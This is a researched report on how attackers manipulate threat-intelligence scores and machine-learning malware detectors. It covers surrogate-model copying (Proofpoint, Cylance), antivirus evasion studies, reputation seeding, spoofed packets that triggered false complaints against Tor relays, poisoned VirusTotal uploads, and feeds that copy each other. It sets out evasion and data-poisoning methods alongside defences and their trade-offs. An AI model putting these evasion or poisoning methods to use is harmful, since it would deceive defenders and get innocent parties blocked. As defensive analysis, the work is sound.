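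Attackers who want to hide something malicious have a reason to stay near the classifier's decision boundary, because the item still has to work. A server that controls hijacked machines, for example, can't lose every feature that makes it look like one. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) formally defines an attack that uses a classifier's scores. The attacker can make a limited number of queries and change the input by a limited amount, and succeeds once the classifier no longer favours the correct label. An attack that stops at that point leaves the item just over the boundary.

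In another MITRE ATLAS case, researchers inserted one string into each of the domain names that 16 families of botnets (networks of hijacked devices) generate automatically. This cut the detection rate for every family to below 25 per cent.

### The Proofpoint email scores

Proofpoint sells a filter that scores incoming email. Security researchers Pearce and Landers found that the filter left its scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. They published code for building a "copy-cat model" from those scores (*Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, 2019).

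According to MITRE ATLAS, researchers sent many emails through an email filter, collected the scores and trained a neural network to reproduce them. The scores generally ranged from 1 to 999, and a higher score meant a safer email, the opposite of a threat feed's confidence score. The copy showed the researchers which words raised or lowered an email's score. They then wrote malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter.

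NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's vulnerability database entry, covers versions of Proofpoint's filter up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title swaps two digits of the identifier, accepts that the problem affected every version but rates it 3.7 out of 10, or low. The company said the researchers had copied an interim score that the filter used only for spam and never directly to block a message. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and the company said this kind of bulk copying wouldn't work on it.

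MITRE ATLAS describes the better scores as a bypass of the filter. If Proofpoint's account is right, that is an overstatement, because the filter could still have stopped an email with a good interim score. Neither the NVD entry nor Proofpoint's reply reports how many of the emails would have reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that outsiders can copy a scoring system from its outputs, but weaker evidence that a copy is enough to get malicious email delivered.

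Some scores leaked through bounce messages. When a customer's mail server returned an email because the recipient didn't exist, the header containing the scores went back with it. Proofpoint advised customers to have the filter check recipients first, which would prevent those bounces. Customers could also remove the header without weakening the filter, but many used it to see the scores in other software.

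### The Cylance bypass

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two Skylight researchers found a bias in that model. The product gave every file a score from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the safest. Its detailed logs included the scores, and the installed software contained the scoring model, so the researchers could score as many files as they liked on their own computer.

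They found that the model strongly favoured text from one well-known legitimate program. When they added some of that text to malicious files, the scores rose sharply. The score for a modified version of Mimikatz, a hacking tool, rose from −852 to +999. In a test of 384 malicious files, the product rated 88.54 per cent as benign, with an average score of 750. Simple changes therefore moved many of the files far past the boundary, as in a maximum-confidence attack.

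The product also had an override for certain families of programs, which worked much like a list of exceptions. MITRE ATLAS attributes the bypass to this override. Skylight Cyber, however, says its researchers decided that imitating a program on the list would be too difficult, and used the list only as a clue to which software the main model might score favourably. If so, a list of exceptions can help an attacker even if they never get a program onto it.

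Skylight Cyber called the bypass universal, but BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the technique could bypass only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) cites both a reported success rate of about 85 per cent and the 50 per cent that Cylance found in its own tests. The center, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, considered that the attack took little effort at either success rate.

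Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019, the day Cylance says it learned of the flaw, and Cylance began distributing a patch by 21 July. BlackBerry listed three changes:

- The software that extracts a file's features now checks for tampering.
- The model detects when certain features have a disproportionate effect on the score.
- The model no longer uses the features that were easiest to manipulate.

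BlackBerry announced in *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) that it had asked SE Labs, an outside testing firm, to check the fix. Skylight Cyber reported on 7 September that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and said it could not verify the fix in the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published technique but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave room for others. It based this partly on image-recognition systems with similar models, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

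### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 11 Windows antivirus products using only their verdicts, without their scores. They trained a surrogate model to imitate each product, and on average the surrogates agreed with the real products on 97.43 per cent of files. Malware altered using the surrogates evaded detection 83.78 per cent of the time. Over seven months, as the products kept changing, agreement fell by only 1.59 per cent.

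Verdicts were enough partly because most detections depended on very little of the file. For about 93 per cent of the malware samples, the team could link the verdict to fewer than 20 positions in the file. The tests covered only files of up to 1 MB, and the products scanned them only while they weren't running, so an antivirus product may still catch a program by what it does after it starts.

Yang and colleagues also altered copies of harmless programs so that products flagged them as malicious. The risk is limited for a feed that lists hashes, because blocking the altered copy's hash would not block the original. The risk is greater if a product's maker responds by writing a broader rule that also matches the original.

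Attacks on Android malware detectors can need very few queries once the attacker has a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an attack that practises on a surrogate to learn which changes to malware tend to help it evade detection. It achieved an evasion rate of 78.8 per cent. With a limit of 20 queries per app, it used an average of 3.6 when the surrogate closely resembled the target and 7.4 across all the combinations tested. The strongest earlier Android attack in the comparison averaged 6.5 and 9.3 queries, respectively.

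In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) altered Android malware and roughly halved the number of VirusTotal products that detected it. Any confidence score that depends on that count would have fallen too. They also argue that earlier studies exaggerated their success by checking only that altered apps installed and started, when many no longer worked properly. Scano and colleagues instead compared what each app did before and after the changes.

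Other results favour the defenders. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tested a protected malware classifier against two attacks that relied on queries alone. One succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time after an average of 2,847 queries, and the other 18.7 per cent of the time after 1,923. But an attack that approximated the model's gradients (how each feature moves the score) succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time with an average of 38 queries. A good surrogate can supply similar information, so an attacker who has one may not need as many queries as the first two attacks did.

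*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of the ten leading antivirus products it tested resisted altered malware fairly well, while some products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. The attacks used general-purpose tools, several of which their makers had trained against a different classifier. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that generic methods struggled against real products, while attacks based on close study of each product did much better.

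None of these experiments used a general-purpose AI agent. REPLICANT chooses its changes with a model trained for that one task, so its query counts are a poor estimate of how many queries an agent would need.

### Building a reputation before misusing it

Some systems trust an item because of its history, which an attacker can exploit by first giving the item a good record. Elastic's *Dismantling Smart App Control* (2024) examines two such systems in Windows. SmartScreen checks downloaded files when a user opens them. Smart App Control queries a Microsoft cloud service about programs as they start. It allows programs recognised as safe, and unknown ones only if they have a valid digital signature.

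Elastic's researchers tested what they call reputation seeding, in which an attacker introduces a program that looks harmless and uses it for an attack later. They ran a sample on a single machine, and Smart App Control labeled it good after about two hours. SmartScreen appeared to require wider use before trusting a program, which would make seeding slower and more expensive.

An attacker can avoid the wait by misusing a program that already has a good reputation. Elastic found many trusted programs that would run other people's code. Its researchers also changed parts of a trusted file, and it kept its good label even though Microsoft had never seen the new hash. They suspect that the service uses file similarity or machine learning as well as exact hashes. Windows has undocumented functions that show how far it trusts a file, so an attacker could check whether a modified file was still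 trusted.

Elastic sells its own security software, and Microsoft may have changed the service since 2024. The two-hour result comes from one sample, so it shows that seeding was possible but not how long it usually takes. A threat feed could have the same weakness if it treats a long, quiet history as evidence that a domain is safe. An attacker could register a domain, run a harmless site on it for months and then use it to distribute malware.

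As a partial remedy, Elastic recommends looking closely at downloaded programs that appear on only one computer in an organisation, though this would flag specialist software with a single legitimate user too. It also recommends watching what programs do after they start, since a good reputation doesn't hide an attack in progress.

### What the defences cost

MITRE ATLAS, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, recommends publishing fewer technical details, obscuring a model's outputs and limiting the number of queries. Each measure makes a surrogate harder to build, but also makes the system less useful to honest users.

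**Coarser outputs.** A system can return a grade or a verdict instead of a number. In the made-up system, this would stop an outsider from working out the weights after two comparisons, but subscribers could no longer set their own thresholds, and analysts would find it harder to decide which of two "high" alerts to examine first. The clearest evidence that hiding scores isn't enough comes from Yang and colleagues, whose surrogates learned from verdicts alone. An operator also has to check for scores in less obvious places. Proofpoint's were in email headers and Cylance's were in log files, where they were useful to customers or support staff.

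**Rate limits** hinder someone who is building a surrogate more than someone who already has one. Yang and colleagues needed about 67 queries per malware sample and collected some 120,000 samples, or about 8 million queries per product. At 500 queries a day, that would take one account 44 years. A hundred accounts would need about 160 days, and the seven-month test suggests that a copy built over that time could still be accurate. The limit would barely slow REPLICANT, which averages 7.4 queries per app, but an incident response team with 10,000 hashes to check would have to wait 20 days.

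A limit on the vendor's server also does nothing if the model runs on the customer's computer, as Cylance's did. Yang and colleagues took less than two seconds on average to run all the queries for a sample, which suggests that they too used locally installed products.

Delaying each verdict by a day would stretch an attack of seven queries to a week if each query depends on the last answer. It would do little against someone collecting training data, who can submit thousands of files at once and get all the answers a day later. The two-hour wait for a good label did not prevent Elastic's seeding test. Honest subscribers would also get their warnings a day late. An operator could block an item immediately and delay only the published score, but an attacker watching for the block would still learn the verdict.

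A service can try to detect probing by recording submissions and looking for long series of nearly identical items. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* argues that this makes attacks with thousands of queries easier to detect, but gives no detection rate for them. An attack with four or seven queries leaves much less to find, particularly if the queries come from different accounts. Someone training a surrogate may submit files that don't resemble each other at all. False alarms are also likely, because software developers submit successive versions of the same program and malware analysts compare close variants. The service also has to store what its customers submit, which some of them may not accept.

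After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center advised organisations to assume that attackers will find ways to manipulate a machine-learning model, to use signatures and rules alongside it, and to check files at another point, such as a mail server or web proxy. An attacker with a good copy of one model would then also have to get past a check that the copy doesn't imitate. The second check adds much less protection if it relies on the same features as the first or if both get their verdicts from the same supplier.

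## Planting false evidence in sensors, reports and sample collections

An attacker who knows what raises a score still has to supply the evidence. Three kinds of system accept evidence from almost anyone: network sensors that log whatever reaches them, forms and mailboxes for abuse reports, and public collections of malware samples. An attacker can plant an indicator through one of these without breaking in, and may not even need a dishonest reporter, because an honest one will unknowingly pass on a false record.

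### Forged source addresses

Every packet on the internet has a source address, which the sending computer fills in. A sender can fill in somebody else's address (spoofing). A hosting company can prevent this by dropping outgoing packets whose source addresses don't belong to its own customers (egress filtering), but not every company does.

A sensor usually records the time, the two addresses, the port numbers and what the firewall did. The Tor Project's public ticket *Hetzner abuse complaints on port 22* includes four such lines, spanning four minutes on 28 October 2024, which a server operator copied from a complaint. Each line lists the operator's server as the source and port 22, the usual port for remote logins over SSH, as the destination. The firewall denied two of the requests and blocked the other two as attempted reconnaissance. A real scan would leave the same lines. The sensor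 did receive the packets, so only the source address in such a record is false.

SSH runs over TCP, which opens every connection with three messages:

1. The client sends a request to connect, called a SYN.
2. The server sends a SYN-ACK to the source address on the request. It includes a 32-bit number that the client can't easily predict.
3. The client sends an ACK that contains this number plus one.

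If the source address is forged, the server's reply goes to the real owner of the address. The forger doesn't see the number in that reply, which the sender must return to complete the connection, and would have to guess it from about 4.3 billion possibilities. Unlike an unanswered request, a completed connection is therefore good evidence that the sender could read replies to that address.

| What the sensor recorded | What it shows about the source address |
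|---|---|
| A UDP packet, or a TCP request that got no further | Somebody sent a packet with this address on it |
| A completed TCP connection | The sender could receive replies sent to this address |
| A completed connection and a login attempt | The same, plus what the sender was trying to do |

Even a completed connection doesn't identify a person. Hundreds of customers may share one address through a VPN or a mobile network. An attacker who buys a VPN subscription can carry out a real attack from the shared address, and the logs will be accurate. If a feed then lists the address, its subscribers will block all the other customers too.

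The effect on a score depends on whether the system separates these kinds of record. If a MISP user's script turned every firewall entry into a sighting, one forged packet would restore an old listing from 16 to its full base score of 80, as in the earlier example. A forged packet could also supply the sensor evidence for a score of 90 under CISA's method, if the sensors count unanswered requests.

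Counting distinct reporters doesn't help much here either. An attacker could send forged packets to the networks of 100 different organisations that automatically and honestly report what they see. The logarithm at the start of AbuseIPDB's calculation would rise from 0 for one report to 4.6 for 100, just as it would for 100 real victims. AbuseIPDB bans reporting incomplete connections, but this prevents the attack only if its users follow the ban.

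The sensor's operator can detect a forged address by answering the request and waiting for the third message. The address's owner can also detect the forgery by looking for replies to connections their machine never opened.

### The campaign against Tor relays

Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through several volunteer-run servers, called relays. Only the last relay, called the exit relay, contacts the website or service the user wants, so a non-exit relay would not normally try SSH logins on strangers' machines. A small group of servers called directory authorities maintains the list of relays.

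In late 2024 someone sent connection requests around the world, forging the source addresses to be those of Tor directory authorities and non-exit relays. Networks that received the packets sent automated complaints to the companies hosting the real servers, including Hetzner and OVH. *Defending the Tor network* (2024), the Tor Project's own account by gus, dates the first complaints to 20 October.

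A few packets were enough to trigger an abuse complaint. The Tor Project's *Dir auths getting abuse complaints about port 22 scanning* describes a complaint about roughly one connection every several hours, to addresses that didn't answer on port 22. An operator replying to Morgan in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* had received a "port scanning" complaint based on three packets.

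Some complaints made the evidence sound stronger than it was. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), these complaints reported many failed SSH logins as part of a brute-force (password-guessing) attack. But a login attempt requires a completed connection, so if the source addresses were forged, the sensors could not have seen anyone try a password from them.

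Much of the reporting came from one security company. Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator, wrote to a mailing list for network engineers that the company complained to the owner of any address that sent even one request to port 22. He said it told him it had logged 1.3 billion attacks in 24 hours, or about 15,000 a second, and that VirusTotal lookups showed the source addresses were infected. A bad record on VirusTotal may be a reason to distrust an address, but it can't show who sent a particular packet. The directory authorities' operators also traced complaints to two other organisations, one of them CERT.br, Brazil's national incident response team.

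Bourdon was one of the first to work out what was happening. His logs showed no outgoing SSH connections, and he was ready to dismiss the complaint until he noticed that all four of his relays were receiving a trickle of replies from port 22 on machines around the world. A log from mick (2024), another operator, contains two of these replies, both refusing a connection. One came from an address that the complaint on the Hetzner ticket also lists as the supposed target of a different relay. Packets from the complaining network were therefore reaching relays, and anyone who compared them with the relays' outgoing traffic could have seen that the requests were forged.

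On 7 November, 18 days after the first complaints, the Tor Project announced that the source had been found and shut down, and credited Andrew Morris of GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet-wide scanning, and anonymous contributors. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, wrote in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024) that anyone could repeat the attack from a hosting company without egress filtering.

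The Tor Project says that only a few relays temporarily went offline and that users noticed nothing. Operators on the mailing list thought this might understate the damage, since most relay operators weren't on the list. One of them, Marie, lost ten servers at the hosting company IONOS and had got only two back, though she thought having 13 very cheap servers might also have looked like abuse. The operator who posted the Hetzner ticket shut down his own relays to avoid losing his other servers there.

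Some also doubted that the forging had stopped. In the forum discussion of *Defending the Tor network*, one operator counted 431 packets from port 22 on one relay and 66 on another relay, which had started only after the announcement. Machines that had never run a relay received none. These counts don't settle the question, because Dingledine had counted ten Tor relays that accepted connections on port 22. A relay that contacts one of them gets the same kind of reply, while a machine outside Tor doesn't. Another operator reported in the same discussion that a provider had just closed one of his relays. An old complaint could have caused this, because Dingledine had warned that providers would take days to work through the backlog.

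The attacker's identity and aim are less clear than the method. The Tor Project named no culprit and said only that the intent "seems to have been" to disrupt Tor by getting its addresses onto blocklists. Enkidu (2024) had guessed the same in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, because a blocklist would affect all of a relay's traffic and not just port 22. The Tor Project documented suspended accounts and hosting companies that blocked directory authorities, but no change in any feed's confidence score. The campaign is strong evidence that forged packets can make honest organisations accuse the wrong party, but much weaker evidence about how far such accusations raise scores.

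### Abuse reports from strangers

An attacker can file a false report without sending any packets. A typical report contains the reporter's account or email address, the accused address, a time, a category such as "port scan" and some text or log lines. A false report can look convincing because it contains the same things as a real one, and the recipient can't see what happened on the reporter's network.

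Even the reporter's identity may be false. In 2021 Cynthia, a participant on an anti-abuse mailing list run by RIPE, the internet address registry for Europe and nearby regions, described emails in which the sender accused her of attacking someone but gave no details. In others, the sender asked her to look at an attached report, but nothing was attached. The emails had failed SPF, a check on whether a server may send mail for a domain, and she doubted that the named senders had written them. She didn't ask for more information because her reply would probably have gone to someone uninvolved.

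AbuseIPDB's rating depends on how many accounts have reported an address, which gives some protection against false reports, although one person may control several accounts. A hosting company that acts on a single complaint lacks this protection and may suspend a customer because of one false report.

A good check is to ask for details that somebody else can verify. If a report gives the exact time, the time zone and both port numbers, the accused party's hosting company can look for a matching entry in its flow records, which summarise the traffic between pairs of addresses. Someone who invents log lines for a report can't add a matching entry to those records. If the reported packet never left the company's network, either the reporter lied or somebody forged the source address.

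This works less well for servers that routinely connect to unfamiliar machines. For example, an attacker could get a search engine's crawler to visit a website and then report the visit as an attack. The flow records would confirm the connection, so the reviewer would also need to know what the crawler had requested.

### Samples uploaded to public collections

Collections such as VirusTotal and MalwareBazaar let outsiders upload suspicious files. They may record each file's hash, upload time, antivirus verdicts and malware family name. MITRE ATLAS lists a case from 2020 in which an unknown person uploaded many altered files to VirusTotal.

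Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived within a short time, with equivalent text strings and code that was 74 to 98 per cent similar. They also had the same compile time, which is when software turned the source code into a program. The researchers found that somebody had made "mutant" versions of a ransomware sample, using a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code.

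Several security companies classified the mutants as the same ransomware, although most of the mutants wouldn't run. The label correctly identified where the code came from but overstated the danger, since a file that doesn't run can't lock anyone's data. The files looked genuine because they contained so much of a real ransomware program, and a product that recognises malware by its code can flag a file without running it.

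Each mutant had a new hash, so it would start with no detections and gain one for every product that recognised the code. In CG-CTI, the pipeline that lets one outside listing qualify an item for automatic blocking, a mutant could become "corroborated" simply because a collection had accepted it. Blocking that hash would neither harm nor protect anyone, because nobody else would have the file. But these planted indicators lengthen blocklists, waste analysis effort and create a false impression that the ransomware is spreading.

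A larger risk is that antivirus companies use such files to train their models. MITRE says that the mutants poisoned the data that models use to identify this family, but doesn't report any model's accuracy before and after. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as "ingest poisoning". Its entry repeats MITRE's description, so it doesn't corroborate the claim.

Nobody has established a motive. MITRE lists the actor as unknown, cites no published report and doesn't give the number of samples or the name of the ransomware. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt training data or waste analysts' time, but testing the rewriting tool or probing how antivirus products respond to small changes would have left the same traces.

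Running each file would have exposed most of the mutants, but it's slow. CG-CTI took a median of 157 seconds per sample, and at that rate a single sandbox would need about 18 days for 10,000 files. Some real malware also won't run when it detects a sandbox, so a file that does nothing isn't necessarily broken.

Grouping similar files and counting each group once takes less work. A collection with 40 unrelated samples and 400 near-copies of one of them would count as 40 samples, not 440. The shared compile time helped McAfee's researchers link the files, but an attacker can change the compile time, so similar code is a better basis for grouping.

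Methods that look for unusual entries would probably do worse. *‘Data Poisoning’*, by Mahlangu, January and colleagues, points out that one such method assumes poisoned data look quite different from genuine data. The mutants, however, closely resembled genuine ransomware and were suspicious mainly because they were so similar to each other.

### Remedies and the honest reporters they exclude

Requiring proof of two-way contact is the best defence against forged addresses. It would have stopped at least some of the Tor complaints, because a sensor that never answers can't complete a connection. But it would also exclude everything those sensors see. Some defenders monitor unused addresses that never reply, because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them, and a real scan that hits thousands of these addresses is worth knowing about. The rule would also discard reports of UDP attacks.

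A scoring system could count unanswered requests when measuring the overall amount of scanning but ignore them when scoring individual addresses. This rule helps only if the platform runs the sensor itself or has some reason to trust the reporter, because someone filing a false report can claim a completed connection as easily as an incomplete one.

A reporter's reputation can provide that reason. Corallo (2024), in *A plea to ignore abuse reports*, says that he discards all complaints from networks that have ignored his requests for more information, and that this has removed essentially all the worthless ones. This is one engineer's experience, but the test takes little effort and doesn't depend on how large or well known a reporter is. However, it would exclude a small organisation that reports real attacks but has nobody to answer email.

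Source reputation offers less protection against forged packets, because a respected response team may receive them and report them honestly. It can also fail against a source that builds trust before lying. Mahlangu and colleagues propose a system based on trusted sources, but acknowledge that poisoned data imitating those sources would pose a very different problem.

Stricter forms put off some honest reporters too. In *Anti-social assholes*, another post to the RIPE mailing list, Guilmette (2021) objected to networks that require special reporting channels, arguing that people who receive spam by email should be able to report it by email. The empty complaints that Cynthia received show why networks want forms with required fields. A form can require a time and an address, although this doesn't ensure that they are true.

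Quotas work best against floods of submissions. A limit of 100 reports a day per account wouldn't have affected the complaints based on three packets, but it would hamper a company with 1,000 sensors. A limit on file uploads would have slowed the VirusTotal case, but it would also slow a response team submitting everything it found after a break-in. Counting similar files as one avoids this problem because the team can still upload them all. But it may hide a real outbreak if criminals release hundreds of slightly different versions of the same program.

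Appeals don't exclude any reporters, but they put the work on the accused. How well they worked in the Tor campaign depended on the hosting company. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, Dato (2024) answered four complaints with an explanation and links to other operators' findings, and the hosting company Vultr closed them all. Bourdon (2024), under the same title, reported that Hetzner's legal team told him it had read his analysis. Another operator's provider shut down his relay without contacting him, so he couldn't appeal beforehand.

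Since the Tor campaign, even someone who did scan other machines can appeal a report by plausibly claiming that somebody forged their address. In July 2023 the operator of a non-exit relay learned that his hosting company had received hundreds of port-scanning reports about it, and AbuseIPDB had a page of reports on the address. He said that nobody had broken into the relay and that he had configured it correctly. Paul (2023), in *Receiving abuse reports for Non-Exit Relay*, asked whether an infected computer on the same network could be responsible. Forged packets would have led to the same reports. A record of the traffic leaving that network could have distinguished the two explanations, because it would have included scans from an infected computer but not packets forged elsewhere.

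## When several feeds repeat one false report

In the Tor campaign, the attacker had to send packets to every network that complained. An attacker can reach many feeds with less work, because feeds copy entries from one another. One false report can appear on several lists, and a scoring system that counts listings will count each copy as corroboration.

### How much a second listing adds

Suppose 10,000 addresses might belong on a blocklist and 100 of them are malicious. Each feed lists 60 per cent of the malicious addresses and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Feed A therefore lists 60 malicious addresses and 99 harmless ones, so an address on feed A has a 60 in 159 chance of being malicious, or about 38 per cent. The chance is this low because harmless addresses far outnumber malicious ones.

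Feed B draws on its own investigations, and its errors are independent of feed A's. Feed B also lists 36 of the malicious addresses on feed A and about one of the harmless ones. An address on both feeds therefore has a 97 per cent chance of being malicious.

If B copies A's list, the addresses on both feeds are still the same 60 malicious and 99 harmless ones. The chance that one of them is malicious stays at 38 per cent, and more copies wouldn't change it.

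The same calculation works with odds. The odds that an address is malicious start at 1 to 99. An independent listing multiplies them by 60, because a feed is 60 times as likely to list a malicious address as a harmless one. A copied listing leaves the odds unchanged, because a feed that copies everything is just as likely to copy A's mistakes as A's correct entries.

Many feeds do some of each. The table assumes that B copies a random share of A's entries and judges the rest for itself.

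| Share of A's entries that B copies | Chance that an address on both feeds is malicious |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 49% |
| All | 38% |

Even a little copying can greatly increase the number of errors two feeds share, because independent feeds rarely make the same mistake. On its own, B would repeat about one of A's 99 errors, but if it copies a tenth of A's list, it repeats about 11.

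Two feeds can also share mistakes without copying, for example if one attacker sends forged packets to both feeds' sensors.

Some current systems count listings anyway. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a system that collects entries from five feeds, stores a separate row for each feed that lists an item, and uses the number of feeds as a corroboration signal. Three of the five (URLhaus, ThreatFox and MalwareBazaar) come from the same project, abuse.ch, so a count of two or three may represent only one organisation's work. CG-CTI's rule that one outside listing is enough for automatic blocking has a similar weakness if that listing is a copy.

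### Kaspersky's harmless files

The best-known demonstration of copying involved antivirus companies. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged the file as malicious.

Kaspersky repeated the test with more files for a press tour in early 2010. Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, from the company's own research site, describes what it did:

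1. Staff created 20 clean files.
2. They added fake detections for ten of them to Kaspersky's product.
3. They uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly over the next few days.
4. After ten days, other companies' products were detecting all ten of the files with fake detections. Up to 14 other companies detected them.

A program that counted verdicts could therefore have found up to 15 companies calling a file malicious, even though Kaspersky had made the file and knew it was harmless.

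Kaspersky accepted that copying didn't explain every detection. Some products may have flagged the files because of aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files. Nobody had published a fake verdict for the other ten clean files, so detections of those could have shown how often this happened, but Securelist doesn't report how many products flagged them. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a response from Kaspersky's rival ESET, adds that several of the companies detected only one or two of the files. This suggests that some copied selectively or made their own mistakes, and that few copied everything.

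Securelist blames the copying on the way magazines tested antivirus products. A test could include hundreds of thousands of files, too many for the testers to check, so they relied partly on other scanners' results. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file would lose marks if its rivals had flagged that file. Kaspersky admitted that other companies' results had sometimes influenced its own detections.

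In a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a researcher from each company later defended using several scanners as a first step before closer analysis. They also pointed out that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed its service as a way to validate samples. The experiment shows that a count of verdicts can grow quickly when the first verdict is false, though it doesn't show how much antivirus companies copy each other today.

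### The allegations of 2015

Five years later, Reuters reported an accusation that Kaspersky had used the same weakness to hurt its competitors. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) cited two former employees who said the company had tricked rival products into classifying harmless files as malicious. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said some rivals' products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. Krebs on Security (2015) summarised the Reuters story as saying that Kaspersky had assigned staff to study competitors' software and work out how to fool it.

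Kaspersky denied this. After a second Reuters article, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors into generating false positives". It called its accusers disgruntled former employees and suggested that emails Reuters had obtained might not be genuine. In its reply to the first article, quoted by SecurityWeek, it said the 2010 test was a one-time experiment with harmless files and that it had made the experiment public afterwards.

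Kaspersky Lab also said it had been a victim of the same kind of attack. It said an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, which led to false detections at several companies, including its own.

The chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both companies had experimented with ways to expose firms that blindly accepted their rivals' detections. His account supports the claim that companies planted false evidence to test each other, but not the more serious claim that Kaspersky set out to damage customers' computers, which rests on unnamed sources and disputed emails. Kaspersky's public experiment in 2010 is much stronger evidence that such an attack could work, because the company described what it had done and gave the files to journalists.

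### Following copies through the industry

Security companies rarely publish whom they share data with. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) traced this sharing by sending 30 companies and services harmless programs that imitated malware.

Each time one of the programs ran, it contacted a unique domain name that the researchers controlled. The name contained a short code for the machine it ran on, calculated from the machine's memory size, manufacturer and operating system installation date. The program also left behind a copy of itself that carried the code. If another company ran the copy, the copy added a second code to the name it contacted, so the researchers could see the order in which the machines had run it. They limited each trail to five steps.

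Twenty of the 30 companies ran the programs, but only five shared what they found. Four well-connected companies enriched and redistributed most of the data. According to the slides by Galloway and colleagues, five of the nine antivirus companies in the study took data from threat-intelligence platforms, and only one passed any on. An error at one of the four well-connected companies could therefore reach many others and look like agreement between them.

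The researchers also found a loop in which data could return to a company that had already passed it on. A loop can undermine decay if each returning copy counts as a new sighting, because two companies can then keep an old entry's score high without any new evidence.

Companies shared domains and other network indicators much more often than the programs that had contacted them. In some cases, lookups of a domain outnumbered runs of the program by 20 to 1. A company that receives only the domain can't run the program to check the original finding. It can look up the domain, but a scoring system that counts such lookups as sightings would be counting other defenders' checks.

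Galloway and colleagues warn that this sharing can make observations on crowdsourced platforms less independent than they appear. Their study maps how data travels but doesn't measure how many false entries gain extra listings or higher scores as they spread.

An organisation can mistake its own report for independent confirmation. GitHub's Dependabot team imports reports of malicious software packages from a community repository that combines them from many contributors. The team's head warns in Help Net Security that combining reports removes information about who found what first. An organisation that contributes to such a repository may later import its own finding under somebody else's name and with a later date.

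His remedy is to keep a fingerprint of every report the organisation sends out and discard any incoming record that matches one. Package registries differ on whether capital letters in names are significant, so a returning report can look new if the organisation takes fingerprints before converting names to a common form.

The check catches only an organisation's own reports. A subscriber that never reported an item has no fingerprint to compare, so the check can't show that two outside feeds both copied the item from a third. The article doesn't give a figure for how often GitHub's findings came back.

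### How FeedRank ranks feeds

A subscriber can look for copying by recording which feed lists an entry first. Meier, Gugelmann and colleagues (2018) used this order in *FeedRank* to rank whole feeds without knowing which entries were correct. They wanted an alternative to simple measures, such as a feed's size or the number of entries it adds, because a dishonest provider can inflate these by making entries up.

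FeedRank takes repeated snapshots of every feed and draws a graph of them. An arrow runs from feed X to feed Y if X lists entries that Y already had. The arrow's weight is the share of Y's entries that later appear on X. If 10 of Y's 20 entries later appear on X, the weight is 50 per cent. Meier and colleagues say that X has "confirmed" those entries, but X may only have copied them.

The method then scores the graph with PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank websites. A website gets a high PageRank if other websites with a high PageRank link to it. The calculation imagines a reader who usually follows a link from the current site but sometimes jumps to a random one. The probability of following a link is called the damping factor. FeedRank calculates it from the data:

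damping factor = 1 − 1/l

Here l is the average number of feeds that list an entry one after another, counting only entries that appear on at least two feeds. In the study, l was 2.87, which gives a damping factor of 0.65.

The paper illustrates the graph with three feeds. Every entry on A later appears on B, while C later lists 10 per cent of A's entries and 20 per cent of B's. A gets the highest score. A standard PageRank calculation with a damping factor of 0.65 would give A about 47 per cent of the total, B 31 per cent and C 22 per cent. B would score higher than C even if B had copied everything from A, because C listed the entries they share later than B did.

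FeedRank's second measure is contribution, the share of all entries that a feed listed before any other feed did. If several feeds add an entry at the same time, FeedRank credits the largest one. The final ranking combines contribution with the graph score.

### The test with two dishonest feeds

Meier and colleagues collected 27 free feeds every hour for almost 12 days in 2017, which gave them 277 snapshots and around 40 million entries. Some snapshots were incomplete because of connection problems or providers' limits. Seven feeds from different providers shared enough entries to form a cluster, and one feed seemed to be a subset of another.

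For the real feeds, FeedRank largely agreed with a ranking based on simple measures (the correlation was 0.81). The researchers then added two simulated dishonest feeds:

| Feed | Contents | Rank on simple measures | Rank under FeedRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomFeed | 50,000 new random addresses every hour | 1 | 16 |
| CopyFeed | Everything on the two best-ranked feeds, one hour late | 3 | 20 |

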